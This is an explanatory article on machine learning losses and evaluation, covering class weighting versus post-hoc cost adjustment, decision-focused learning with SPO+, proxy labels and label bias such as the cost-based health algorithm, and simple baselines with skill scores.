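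The figures also come from each run's best point on the test data, so they probably overstate how well both procedures perform. This seems unlikely to explain the main result, because for pneumonia, adjusting afterwards had the lower loss at every stage of training and in every run.

When Autor and colleagues ignored the costs altogether, training without weights and leaving the predictions unadjusted, the predictions did significantly worse than those from weighted training on both the weighted loss and utility for pneumonia. A hospital that trains with ordinary log loss and keeps the standard cut-off would therefore be better off using weights.

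Earlier researchers mostly thought that putting costs into the training loss made little difference. As Autor and colleagues recount, Charles Elkan suggested in 2001 that it might not help much once the decision rule included the costs. Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded in 2022 that including costs in the decision process matters more than the stage at which they enter. An earlier study that shares three authors with *Misaligned by Design* treated pneumonia as a yes-or-no problem and found effects that were statistically significant but practically small. The harm from weighting may therefore grow with the number of classes, though nobody has yet tested this over a wide range of tasks.

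### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing two things that a loss rewards: choosing the right output given the information the model already has about a patient, and extracting more information from the image. Weights correctly reward the choice of output, but they can weaken the reward for extracting more information. With a weight of 99, the best prediction is 0.96 for a patient with a 20% risk and 0.99 for a patient with a 50% risk, so learning to tell these patients apart reduces the loss only slightly.

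The size of this effect depends on the patients' risk. Suppose a model predicts the same risk, the group's average, for every patient in a group, and then learns to split the group into two halves with different risks. The table shows how much the group's average loss falls, assuming the model makes the best possible prediction each time.

| What the model learns | Fall in ordinary log loss | Fall in weighted log loss |
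|---|---|---|
| To split patients at 50% into 30% and 70% | 12% | 6% |
| To split patients at 1% into 0.5% and 1.5% | 2.4% | 5.0% |

Weighting halves the reward for the first split but doubles the reward for the second. At a cut-off of 0.01, only the second split affects who gets treated, so the weights may seem to direct learning to the right place. Autor and colleagues accept that the incentive is stronger at extreme probabilities, and that weighted training might work best where early learning is very easy.

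The theory therefore explains how weighting can do harm, but the evidence that it did comes only from the experiments. One possible reason for the harm is that a network learns what pneumonia looks like mainly from the clearer cases, and needs that to judge the doubtful ones. If so, a loss that gives little reward for learning from the clear cases would also make the model worse near the cut-off. Multiplying all the weights in the loss by the same number wouldn't fix this, because it has much the same effect as taking larger training steps.

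### When predictions feed into a plan

Some decisions are too complicated to make with a cut-off. A delivery firm may predict the travel time on every road in a city and pass the predictions to a solver, a program that searches for the cheapest plan. Researchers call this predict-then-optimise, and *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as still dominant in many applications. The predictor is usually trained with squared error, which does not reflect how the solver will use the predictions.

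Decision-focused learning trains the predictor on the cost of the resulting plans instead. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define the decision loss, which they call the SPO loss, as:

decision loss = true cost of the plan chosen from the predictions − true cost of the best plan

Say two roads take 30 and 32 minutes. A model that predicts 50 and 60 minutes is badly wrong about both, but it sends the driver down the faster road, so its decision loss is zero. A model that predicts 32 and 31 minutes is nearly right about both, but it picks the slower road, so its decision loss is 2 minutes.

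A model with perfect predictions can't make such a mistake. Fitting the data and choosing well conflict when the model has to accept errors somewhere. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial on the method, gives an example with two routes. One route always costs 1. The cost of the other depends on a feature x, such as the weather, and the best choice changes at about x = 1. A straight line fitted to that cost by least squares changes the choice at x = 4, so it picks the wrong route whenever x is between 1 and 4. Another line fits the data worse but changes the choice at the right place.

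For example, suppose the uncertain route costs 4 when x is 0 and 0.5 otherwise. A driver should then take the fixed route only when x is 0.

| x | True cost of the uncertain route | Least-squares line | Alternative line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average squared error | | 0.98 | 1.73 |
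| Average decision loss | | 0.2 | 0 |

The high cost at x = 0 pulls the least-squares line up, so it predicts a cost above 1 at x = 2 and x = 4. The driver therefore takes the fixed route both times and loses 0.5 each time. The alternative line predicts 1.1 at x = 0, which is much too low but still above 1, so the driver makes the right choice. A model flexible enough to curve through all five points would avoid both kinds of error.

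Liu points out that in this example, observations near x = 1 can correct a wrong choice, while observations above x = 4 mostly improve predictions where the best route is already clear. A team that pays for each new observation should therefore collect data mainly on cases where the best choice is in doubt.

### A surrogate for decision loss

Like accuracy, decision loss is hard to train on directly because a small change in the predictions usually leaves the plan unchanged. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that classification error is a special case of decision loss, and they derive a surrogate loss, SPO+, that training can minimize instead.

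Let c be the list of true costs and ĉ the list of predicted costs. A plan w is a list of numbers that marks, for instance, which roads a driver takes, and c·w is its total cost. If w*(c) is the best plan for the true costs, the surrogate is:

SPO+ = [largest value of (c − 2ĉ)·w over all allowed plans w] + 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c)

Elmachtoub and Grigas derive this formula by replacing parts of the decision loss with larger quantities that are easier to handle, so SPO+ is never below the decision loss. SPO+ is also convex in the predictions.

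For a choice between two routes, the formula becomes much simpler. If the better route is truly d minutes faster and the model predicts that it is d̂ minutes faster, then:

SPO+ = max(0, d − 2d̂)

The table shows the values when the better route is 10 minutes faster. A negative prediction means the model predicts that this route will be slower.

| Predicted advantage of the better route | Decision loss | SPO+ | Squared error of the predicted advantage |
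|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 10 | 20 | 225 |
| −1 | 10 | 12 | 121 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 81 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

When the predicted advantage moves from −5 to −1 minutes, the decision loss stays at 10, but SPO+ falls from 20 to 12, so training gets a signal that the prediction is improving. SPO+ reaches zero once the model predicts at least half of the true advantage. It has the same shape as the hinge loss and is identical to it in yes-or-no classification. Unlike squared error, it doesn't penalise predicting an advantage of 20 minutes, because the driver would still take the right route.

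SPO+ is consistent with decision loss if the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average and a single plan is best for the average costs. Squared error is also consistent under these conditions. Squared error trains a model to predict averages, and the solver needs only those, because a route's average time is the sum of its roads' average times. Any advantage of SPO+ must therefore come from the limits of real models and data.

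In Elmachtoub and Grigas' shortest-path experiments, the advantage generally grew as the true pattern became less linear and their linear model could represent it less well. Trained with SPO+, the linear model even beat a random forest, a more flexible method that averages many decision trees. In *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, Heyuan Liu and Grigas (2021) prove how far a low SPO+ loss guarantees a low decision loss. They also report good results against absolute and squared error on investment portfolios and on classification with unequal costs.

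### The price of solving the problem during training

SPO+ adjusts the model's prediction for each example using the best plan for the costs 2ĉ − c. These costs depend on the current prediction, so the solver has to run again each time the example is used. With 1,000 past days of data and 100 passes through them, the solver runs 100,000 times. If each run takes one second, this adds almost 28 hours to the training. Finding a route through a small road network takes far less than a second, but scheduling a fleet of lorries can take much longer.

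Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025), in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, reduce this computation by running the solver only occasionally. Between runs, they train on an ordinary smooth loss whose targets they adjust using information from the last solution. On two types of problem, their method matched or beat other decision-focused methods with far fewer solver runs.

Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, avoid using the solver during training. When a plan's cost is a simple sum, multiplying every predicted cost by ten doesn't change the best plan, so only the relative sizes of the predicted costs matter. But if the true costs are ten times as high, a bad plan wastes ten times as much. They therefore scale each list of true costs to a vector of length 1, train the model to predict the scaled list with squared error, and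 weight each example by the original length. For instance, the cost lists (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), but the second counts ten times as much in the loss.

Wan and Liu tested this on simulated data for a 5 × 5 grid of roads, with 20 trials of each setting. Their method trained 4 to 100 times faster than the decision-focused methods they compared it with. It made better decisions than they did when a linear model suited the data, and remained competitive when the true pattern was strongly curved. However, the weights don't depend on the layout of the road network, so they don't reflect which roads are real alternatives to each other. The results still suggest that a reweighted squared error can sometimes provide much of the benefit of decision-focused learning.

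### When each approach works better

The X-ray experiment and the route example don't directly contradict each other. Class weighting makes an example count for more because of its true class, even if no plausible prediction would change the decision, while decision loss counts an error only if it leads to a worse decision. Autor and colleagues tested class weighting, so their results are weak evidence against decision-focused learning. The models also differed. A large neural network can represent very complicated patterns in an X-ray, but a straight line has to be wrong somewhere, and the training loss determines where.

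*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically when it is better to fit a probability model with log loss and then find the best decision for it, and when it is better to pick the version of the model whose decisions would have worked out best on the past data. The answer depends on how the mismatch between the model and reality compares with the random error that comes from having limited data. Fitting the probabilities first leads to better decisions when the mismatch is small by comparison, and training on the decisions does when it is large. When the two are about equal, either can do better, because training on decisions reduces the systematic error but makes the result depend more on which data the team happened to collect.

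More data can therefore strengthen the case for decision-focused learning, as long as the team keeps the same imperfect model. Random error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, but the error from the model's mismatch with reality stays. Suppose the two errors are equal at 1,000 examples. With 100 examples, the random error is about three times as large as the mismatch error, which favours fitting the probabilities. With 100,000 examples, it is a tenth as large, which favours training on the decisions. If the team uses the extra data to train a more flexible model, the mismatch error shrinks too, and the case for decision-focused learning weakens again.

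With little data, decision loss also wastes information. If a road takes 90 minutes instead of the predicted 50, but the driver has a 30-minute alternative, the error doesn't change the choice of route, so the decision loss is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Squared error uses that observation to improve the prediction, which may help on a day when the alternative is closed. Squared error isn't always better with little data, though. In Wan and Liu's tests on choosing items for a knapsack, their reweighted loss beat ordinary squared error most clearly with 100 to 400 examples.

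If costs are likely to change, that is a reason to train the model for accurate predictions. In the example with five points, suppose the price of the fixed route falls from 1 to 0.6. The alternative line still predicts 0.9 and 0.7 at x = 2 and x = 4, so the driver now takes the fixed route there, although the other route costs only 0.5. The line is no better than least squares at the new price, because the team chose it for one decision and its predictions are unreliable for others. A hospital whose departments use different cut-offs would have the same problem if it trained a model on one department's costs.

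For a decision with a simple cut-off, it makes sense to start with log loss, check the calibration near the cut-off and apply the costs afterwards. Decision-focused learning is more attractive when a firm solves the same planning problem every day with stable costs and has to use a simple model, perhaps because its staff need to understand it. Either way, the team should compare the candidates by the cost of their decisions on held-out data, because the model with the lowest prediction error may not make the least costly decisions.

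### Attempts to combine the two

A team can also include both aims in one loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggested mixing decision loss with squared error to avoid predictions that lead to good decisions but look nothing like the data. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, do something similar for models that forecast a whole distribution. For a single quantity such as wind speed, their loss is:

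(1 − v) × CRPS + v × cost of the decision based on the forecast

The weight v is between 0 and 1. Only the true distribution minimises CRPS, and no forecast leads to better decisions on average than the true distribution, so only the true distribution minimises the combined loss as long as v is below 1. The weight affects where a model with limited capacity makes its errors.

They tried this for a wind farm off Norway that has to promise an amount of power six hours ahead. Very high winds are the main danger, because the turbines shut down for safety and output falls from its maximum to zero. If the farm promises a share a of its capacity and can deliver only P, its cost in their main setting is:

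−a + 5 × max(a − P, 0)²

If the chance of a shutdown is 20% and the farm otherwise runs at full power, the average cost of promising a fraction a of its capacity is −a + 5 × 0.2 × a². The minimum is −0.25, when the farm promises half of its capacity. If a forecast wrongly puts the chance of a shutdown at 5%, the farm will promise all of its capacity, and its average cost will rise to 0. Winds in the shutdown range occur about 5% of the time, so predicting them badly has little effect on a model's ordinary score.

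With v at 0.9, a diffusion model forecast better than it did when trained on CRPS alone for hours when the wind was near or above the shutdown speed. CRPS improved by 12%, the cost of decisions fell by 11%, and the gap between the farm's predicted and actual costs shrank by 22%. Forecasts became slightly worse at wind speeds where the turbines run steadily at full power.

However, the average cost over all hours, which is what the operator pays, stayed roughly flat. Raeth and Ludwig selected the windiest hours by actual wind, and any model that predicts high winds more often tends to look better in hours selected this way. So the 11% doesn't show that the farm would save money overall. A second type of model improved consistently in the windiest hours only when the penalty for falling short was twice as high.

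Their method had even less effect on costs in a test on frost protection in Berlin. Frost occurred in about a quarter of the winter observations, so training on CRPS already strongly favored predicting it well. The expected costs became more accurate, but with v above 0.5 some forecasts became far too narrow around the freezing point. The method also requires tuning v for each task and training a separate model for each user's costs, which gives up a main advantage of probability forecasts.

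*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) studies planners that hedge against errors in predicted costs. One method trains the predictor with ordinary SPO+ and hedges only when making the plan. The other includes the same hedging in the training loss. In simulated transport problems, including the hedging in the loss led to decisions that were as good or better, even though the predictions were less accurate. A firm that includes the costs of wrong decisions in its training loss should therefore base that loss on the decision rule it will actually use, including any safety margin its planners add.

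## What if the recorded label is not what the project cares about?

A hospital can choose a sound loss function, calibrate its model and set the right cut-off, and still give extra care to the wrong patients if the label in its records isn't what it wants to know. For example, if the hospital wants to find the sickest patients but trains its model to predict medical bills, even a perfect model will find the patients with the highest bills, who may not be the sickest.

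### Why test scores can't reveal a bad target

Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, separate two functions that are easy to confuse. Let Y* be the outcome the team cares about, such as how ill a patient will be next year, which is missing from its data. The team does have other recorded outcomes U, such as bills, diagnoses and hospital stays. A function g turns these into a proxy target Y, and a model f predicts that proxy from what the team knows about each patient, X:

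Y = g(U), and f(X) ≈ Y

The team can test f by comparing its predictions with Y on held-out data. Testing g would require comparing Y with Y*, but the team doesn't have Y*, so people who know the subject have to judge whether g makes sense.

Suppose two patients each need 10 days of nursing care, but one lives far from a clinic and receives only 6. A model that predicts 10 and 6 matches the recorded days of care exactly, although it underestimates the second patient's need by 40%. A model that predicts 10 for both is right about their needs but gets a worse test score. As Passi and Barocas point out, test data usually get their labels the same way as training data, so they contain the same mistakes.

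If a label understates everyone's needs by the same proportion, the hospital can still use it to rank patients. Label bias, in which the error depends systematically on who the person is or where they live, is a more serious problem. Autor (2025) notes in the lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* that a label can be right on average but too low for one group and too high for another. For example, a label might overstate need by 1 visit a year for 80 patients and understate it by 4 visits for 20 others. The average error is zero, but the 20 patients will get too little care.

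### An algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, they apply such algorithms to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients along with their medical records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the program and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

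The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year. It did not use race as an input, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients averaged $35,541 in costs that year and White patients $34,059, so an auditor who checked only costs would have found little wrong.

But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

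The algorithm missed this difference because it predicted costs, and Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An accurate prediction of costs would therefore underestimate how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other possible barriers to care, including transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

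To estimate how a fairer selection would change who gets help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. But a hospital shouldn't expect that result from retraining its model, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a model would have to predict.

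### What happened with other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest in data held back from training.

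| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | **16.5%** | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | **21.5%** | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | **14.8%** | **26.7%** |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. That result is a better guide to what a new label can achieve than the simulated 46.5%. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse than the one trained on total costs at finding expensive patients, but it found almost as much avoidable cost.

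There were reasons to predict costs. The program aimed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. But programs of this kind mainly prevent medical crises, and they increase some costs, such as home help. Predicting avoidable costs would therefore have matched the goal more closely, even for a hospital that cared only about money.

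A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. And the sickest patients aren't necessarily the ones the program would help most. A hospital would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the extra care to find the ones it would help most. Health systems generally assume instead that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most.

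The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They left the inputs and training process unchanged.

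### How extra information can make decisions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that when a label is biased, giving a model more information about each person can make its predictions worse. Their main example is a tool that estimates whether someone will commit another crime. Developers train such tools on arrests, because no record exists of every crime.

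Suppose two neighborhoods are each half occasional offenders, who commit one offense a year, and half frequent offenders, who commit three. In the heavily policed neighborhood, each offense has a 50% chance of leading to an arrest. In the other, the chance is 10%. A court wants to assess people who were arrested at least once last year.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of arrest, occasional offender | 50% | 10% |
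| Yearly chance of arrest, frequent offender | 88% | 27% |
| Frequent offenders among people with an arrest last year | 64% | 73% |
| Their chance of another arrest this year | 74% | 22% |
| Prediction from past arrests alone | 63% | 63% |

A model that uses the neighborhood correctly predicts that someone from the heavily policed area is over three times as likely to be arrested again as someone from the other area. But that person is less likely to be a frequent offender, because police there also catch many people who offend only once. A judge who treats the prediction as a measure of danger will be stricter with the wrong person. Without the neighborhood, the model predicts arrests less accurately, but it doesn't rank the two people in the wrong order.

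Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. If, among people with the same values for the model's other inputs, a feature is associated with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse, leaving it out makes the model better at predicting the true outcome. The theorem assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with the feature. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, more information generally helps, as most practitioners expect.

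A team can measure how a feature relates to the proxy, but it usually has to guess how the feature relates to the outcome it cares about. The researchers simulated offending under different assumptions, using real data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Leaving out the neighborhood helped when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people. Including it was better when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data alone can't show which assumption is right.

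Health care allows a more direct test because the records include illness as well as costs. Using a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The model with fewer inputs selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, however many places the program had. It also selected more Black patients.

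### How a team ends up with a distant proxy

Teams often reach a poor target through several reasonable steps. In the car-loan project that Passi and Barocas observed, the target changed from keeping dealers to the quality of leads, then to dealers' willingness to finance them, then to dealers' past decisions, and finally to credit scores above 500. If each of these four steps held for 90% of leads, and the errors were independent, all four would hold for only about 66%.

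The later steps depended on what data the team could get. Dealers had little reason to share their decisions, and US law barred the company from obtaining exact credit scores without each person's consent. Its partners supplied approximate ranges, but these overlapped. One partner might use 476–525 and another 451–500. A single cut-off at 500 removed most of this problem, but many people were in the 476–525 range, which spans the cut-off. The team considered buying better data from a credit bureau, but would have had to pay before finding out whether the data helped.

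By the end, the proxy had also changed how staff understood the project. A business analyst said the project failed because people have bad credit for many different reasons, which makes low scores hard to tell apart. That is a reason the company couldn't predict scores, but it doesn't show that the company couldn't improve its leads.

The most direct target can be less fair than an indirect one. Passi and Barocas point out that a model trained on dealers' past decisions would have repeated any prejudice in them, whereas credit scores might have led dealers to consider people they used to turn away. The team never explicitly discussed these consequences.

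### An experiment on choosing targets

The data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed weighed validity against predictive performance, among other things, when choosing a target. Guo and colleagues tested how software that gives fast feedback on performance affects this choice. They recruited 48 students in science and technical subjects who had all taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. Each participant was asked to build two models from a survey of college students during the COVID-19 pandemic, one to identify respondents whose academic performance had suffered and one to identify those whose mental health had suffered.

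For each task, the survey offered ten yes-or-no answers that could serve as a target. Participants could use one answer or join two with "or", which gave 10 single targets and 45 pairs, or 55 in all. When they picked a target, the software immediately trained a model and showed its sensitivity, the share of positive cases that it found. Each participant used two of four interfaces:

- The basic interface gave no recommendations.
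- The performance interface listed the targets with the highest sensitivity first.
- The relevance interface listed the targets closest in meaning to the goal first, according to a language model's comparison of the wording.
- The combined interface started with targets that no other target beat on both relevance and sensitivity.

With the basic and performance interfaces, participants chose targets that were easier to predict but 1.1 to 1.3 standard deviations less relevant. Participants with the basic interface usually began with relevant targets and drifted towards those with better scores, even though nothing recommended them. Guo and colleagues call this performance bias. They suggest that people find it easier to pursue a number than a judgment about meaning. Showing relevance as a number seemed to counteract the drift.

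Participants didn't seem to notice the effect. With every interface, they typically rated their final choice as "moderately relevant", and on average they said they had given relevance and performance similar importance.

The relevance score was itself a proxy, and two of the interfaces encouraged people to choose targets that scored well on it. However, the pattern was the same when Guo and colleagues measured relevance from participants' own comparisons of targets. The researchers had also picked survey answers for which relevance and performance were likely to conflict. Sensitivity can also make a model look better than it is, since a model that always answers yes finds every positive case. Above all, the participants were students. Experts may have firmer views about which target makes sense, and Guo and colleagues leave open how far the bias affects them.

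### Which remedies work?

When the records contain several possible labels, training a model on each is an easy first check. Obermeyer and colleagues' three models had fairly similar predictive performance, but the share of Black patients in the top group varied nearly twofold. A difference like that shows that the choice of label matters, but not which label is right.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, try to automate the choice of label. Their method, AEquity, estimates how much data a small neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group's records. If the amounts differ for Black and White patients with the same label, the label may mean different things for the two groups. Using only 1,024 patients from the same health care dataset, the researchers found a clear difference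 among high-risk patients when total costs defined risk, but no significant difference when chronic conditions defined it. This is promising for such a small sample, but the researchers already knew which label was better, and the method could miss a label that was equally wrong for both groups.

Another check is whether the model is predicting something it shouldn't. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the example of a British medical school whose admissions algorithm, trained on the school's past decisions, learned to screen out women and racial minorities. Coston's test compares a model's loss on several acceptable outcomes, such as grades and employment, with its loss on an unacceptable one, such as race, after calibrating the model's scores separately for each outcome. To pass, the model must predict every acceptable outcome better than the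 unacceptable one. A model with losses of 0.50 for grades, 0.55 for employment and 0.52 for race would fail because it predicts race better than employment.

In Coston's admissions example, a model passed the test for gender but not for race. Failing is a reason to look at the target again, but it doesn't prove the target is bad, because the test can miss a real difference in losses. Passing doesn't rule out label bias, since a care-management model could predict illness much better than it predicts race and still underestimate illness in Black patients.

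Expert review can catch problems that a statistical test misses, but how much it helps depends on when the experts are involved. At the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors reviewed individual patients after the algorithm had scored them. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have given an expected share of 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. Experts can probably do more good by questioning the label before training, though they won't always agree. When Guo and colleagues asked four students which of two targets was more relevant, agreement was only moderate, at 0.45 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

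The most convincing remedy is to collect the real outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes outcomes that nobody can fully observe, such as all the crimes a person commits, from those that an organization could measure but finds impractical, such as each patient's needs, which would take a detailed assessment. When measurement is possible but impractical, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the outcome for at least a small group. Even if the group is too small to train a model, the team can use it to compare sets of inputs, and could compare labels the same way. When the outcome is unobservable, the same researchers suggest simulating it under a range of assumptions and checking whether the decision changes.

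The small group has to represent everyone the team will use the model on. *proxymate* (2026), a framework for checking and correcting proxy measures, warns that a proxy can look accurate on the people a team has measured and still give biased estimates for the whole population. For example, if nurses assess only patients who come to appointments, they will miss those who have trouble reaching a doctor, whose needs a cost label is most likely to understate.

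### Can an imperfect proxy still be worth using?

A team may fairly reply that every target is imperfect and that a model only has to improve on current practice. The most relevant target may also be too hard to predict. Guo and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors would most like a warning 12 hours ahead, but reliable warnings 3 or 6 hours ahead may help more patients than unreliable warnings 12 hours ahead.

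Obermeyer and colleagues' figures partly support the reply. The patients who joined the program made up 1.3% of the sample and had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. If the hospital had given the same number of places to the patients with the highest predicted costs, it would have covered 4.7% of the conditions. So selecting patients by predicted cost, even though that label is biased, might have directed more help to sick patients than the hospital's process did. The comparison is rough because doctors had already seen the algorithm's scores and enrollment depended on factors the simulation left out, such as eligibility.

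The hospital already had the records to train a model that predicted health instead. Giving the places to the patients with the worst predicted health would have covered 7.6% of the conditions, and 29.2% of those patients would have been Black, compared with 17.2% when patients were chosen by predicted costs.

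## Which simple baselines should a learned model have to beat?

The hospital's cost model looks useful compared with the hospital's own way of choosing patients, but poor compared with a model that predicts health. Any score means little without a comparison like this. When a disease is rare, accuracy can favour a program that always answers "no". If 100 of 10,000 patients are ill, that program is right 99% of the time, while a model that finds 80 of them but raises 180 false alarms is right only 98%.

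Trivial forecasts can also score well on other measures, such as correlation. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) forecasts the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. Its linear models' forecasts had a correlation of 0.9971 with the real levels, where 1 is perfect. Assuming that tomorrow's level will equal today's gave 0.9973, because the index moves much less in a day than over several years.

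### From a constant to the process now in use

The table lists the usual baselines in rough order of effort.

| Baseline | In the bakery | What a model rules out by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | Bake 120 loaves every day | That it has learned nothing from its inputs |
| The last observed value | Bake what customers wanted yesterday | That it only repeats the recent past |
| A hand-written rule | Bake 120 loaves, or 200 before a holiday | That it has only rediscovered what the staff know |
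| A linear model on a few features | Predict from the weekday and the temperature | That its complexity adds nothing |
| The process now in use | Bake what the baker would have ordered | That the organisation already does as well |

*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a trivial predictor as one that returns a constant or applies a fixed rule with no fitted parameters. It treats that predictor's score as the worst a predictive model should get. The right constant depends on the loss, and for the bakery's costs it is 120 loaves.

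With data about people, a separate constant for each person can be a stronger baseline than one constant for everyone. Suppose one person always rates their happiness at 8 out of 10 and another always at 4. Predicting the average of 6 for both is wrong by 2 points every time. A model can remove that error just by learning to tell the two people apart, but predicting each person's usual rating removes it without a model. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (2017) compares this personal baseline with models that predict people's stress and happiness. On its two datasets, the models typically had only slightly lower errors.

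For anything that changes over time, the standard baseline is the last observed value, which forecasters call the naive or persistence forecast. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains that this is sometimes the best possible forecast. If each day's change is random with an average of zero, past values don't help predict the next change, so a more complex method can win only by luck. Share prices and wind speeds come close to this pattern. A series with a regular cycle needs a seasonal version, such as using last Saturday's demand as the forecast for this Saturday's. In *WeatherBench* (2020), a set of test data for weather models, a useful forecast must beat both a forecast that repeats today's weather and the average weather for that week of the year.

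A plot can hide a model's failure to beat the naive forecast, which repeats the last value. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the naive forecast traces the same curve as the real data, one step late, and that people notice the small horizontal gap between the curves instead of the vertical gap, which is the error. If demand jumps from 100 loaves to 200, the two curves still look close, but the forecast for that day is wrong by 100 loaves.

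A hand-written rule uses what people already know about the task. Zinkevich advises teams to launch without machine learning unless the product requires it, at least until they have data. A spam filter can start by blocking publishers that have sent spam before, and a contact list can put the most recently used names first. He doesn't recommend adding to such rules indefinitely, because a complicated set of rules becomes harder to maintain than a model. A team that switches to a model can use the old rule's output as one of its inputs.

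He also advises keeping the first model simple. The first model usually brings the biggest gain anyway, and the team will have enough trouble getting the right data into it and the right answers out. A linear model is also easier to debug. *Ten Quick Tips for Deep Learning in Biology* (2021) adds that building a simple model in the same software as the planned neural network helps check the data for errors.

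The current process is the only baseline that shows whether the organisation would gain by switching. Zinkevich recommends tracking the current system's performance before designing a model, since a team can't later record what it didn't measure. He also suggests running the old and new systems on the same cases before any user sees the new one. If their answers hardly differ, little will change after the launch, however good the new model's test score is.

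A model that beats the current process can still be the wrong choice. If a hand-written rule would do just as well, the organisation should switch to the rule.

### The skill score

The skill score expresses the comparison with a baseline as one number:

skill = 1 − (model's loss / baseline's loss)

A skill of 1 means the model makes no errors, 0 means it is no better than the baseline, and a negative skill means it is worse than the baseline. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for probability forecasts that uses the Brier score. Its baseline gives every patient the same probability, p, which is the share of patients who are ill. The baseline's Brier score is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of the patients are ill and about 0.01 when 1% are. Where half are ill, a model with a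 Brier score of 0.15 has a skill of 0.40. Where 1% are ill, a model with a Brier score of 0.009 has a skill of only 0.09, although its Brier score looks far better.

Now suppose the bakery's present rule costs it 56 a day in leftovers and missed sales, and a new model would cost it 50. The model's skill is 1 − 50/56, or about 0.11. The result changes considerably with other baselines, whose costs come from the earlier example:

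| Baseline | Cost per day | Skill of a model that costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Bake 100 loaves every day | 70 | 0.29 |
| Bake 110 loaves every day | 60 | 0.17 |
| The present rule | 56 | 0.11 |
| Bake 120 loaves every day | 50 | 0 |

The bakery could therefore save the same 6 a day without a model by baking 120 loaves every day. A team that compared the model only with the present rule would miss this. The skill score also leaves out the cost of running the model. If computing, data and maintenance cost 8 a day, the bakery pays 58 in total, 2 more than it pays now.

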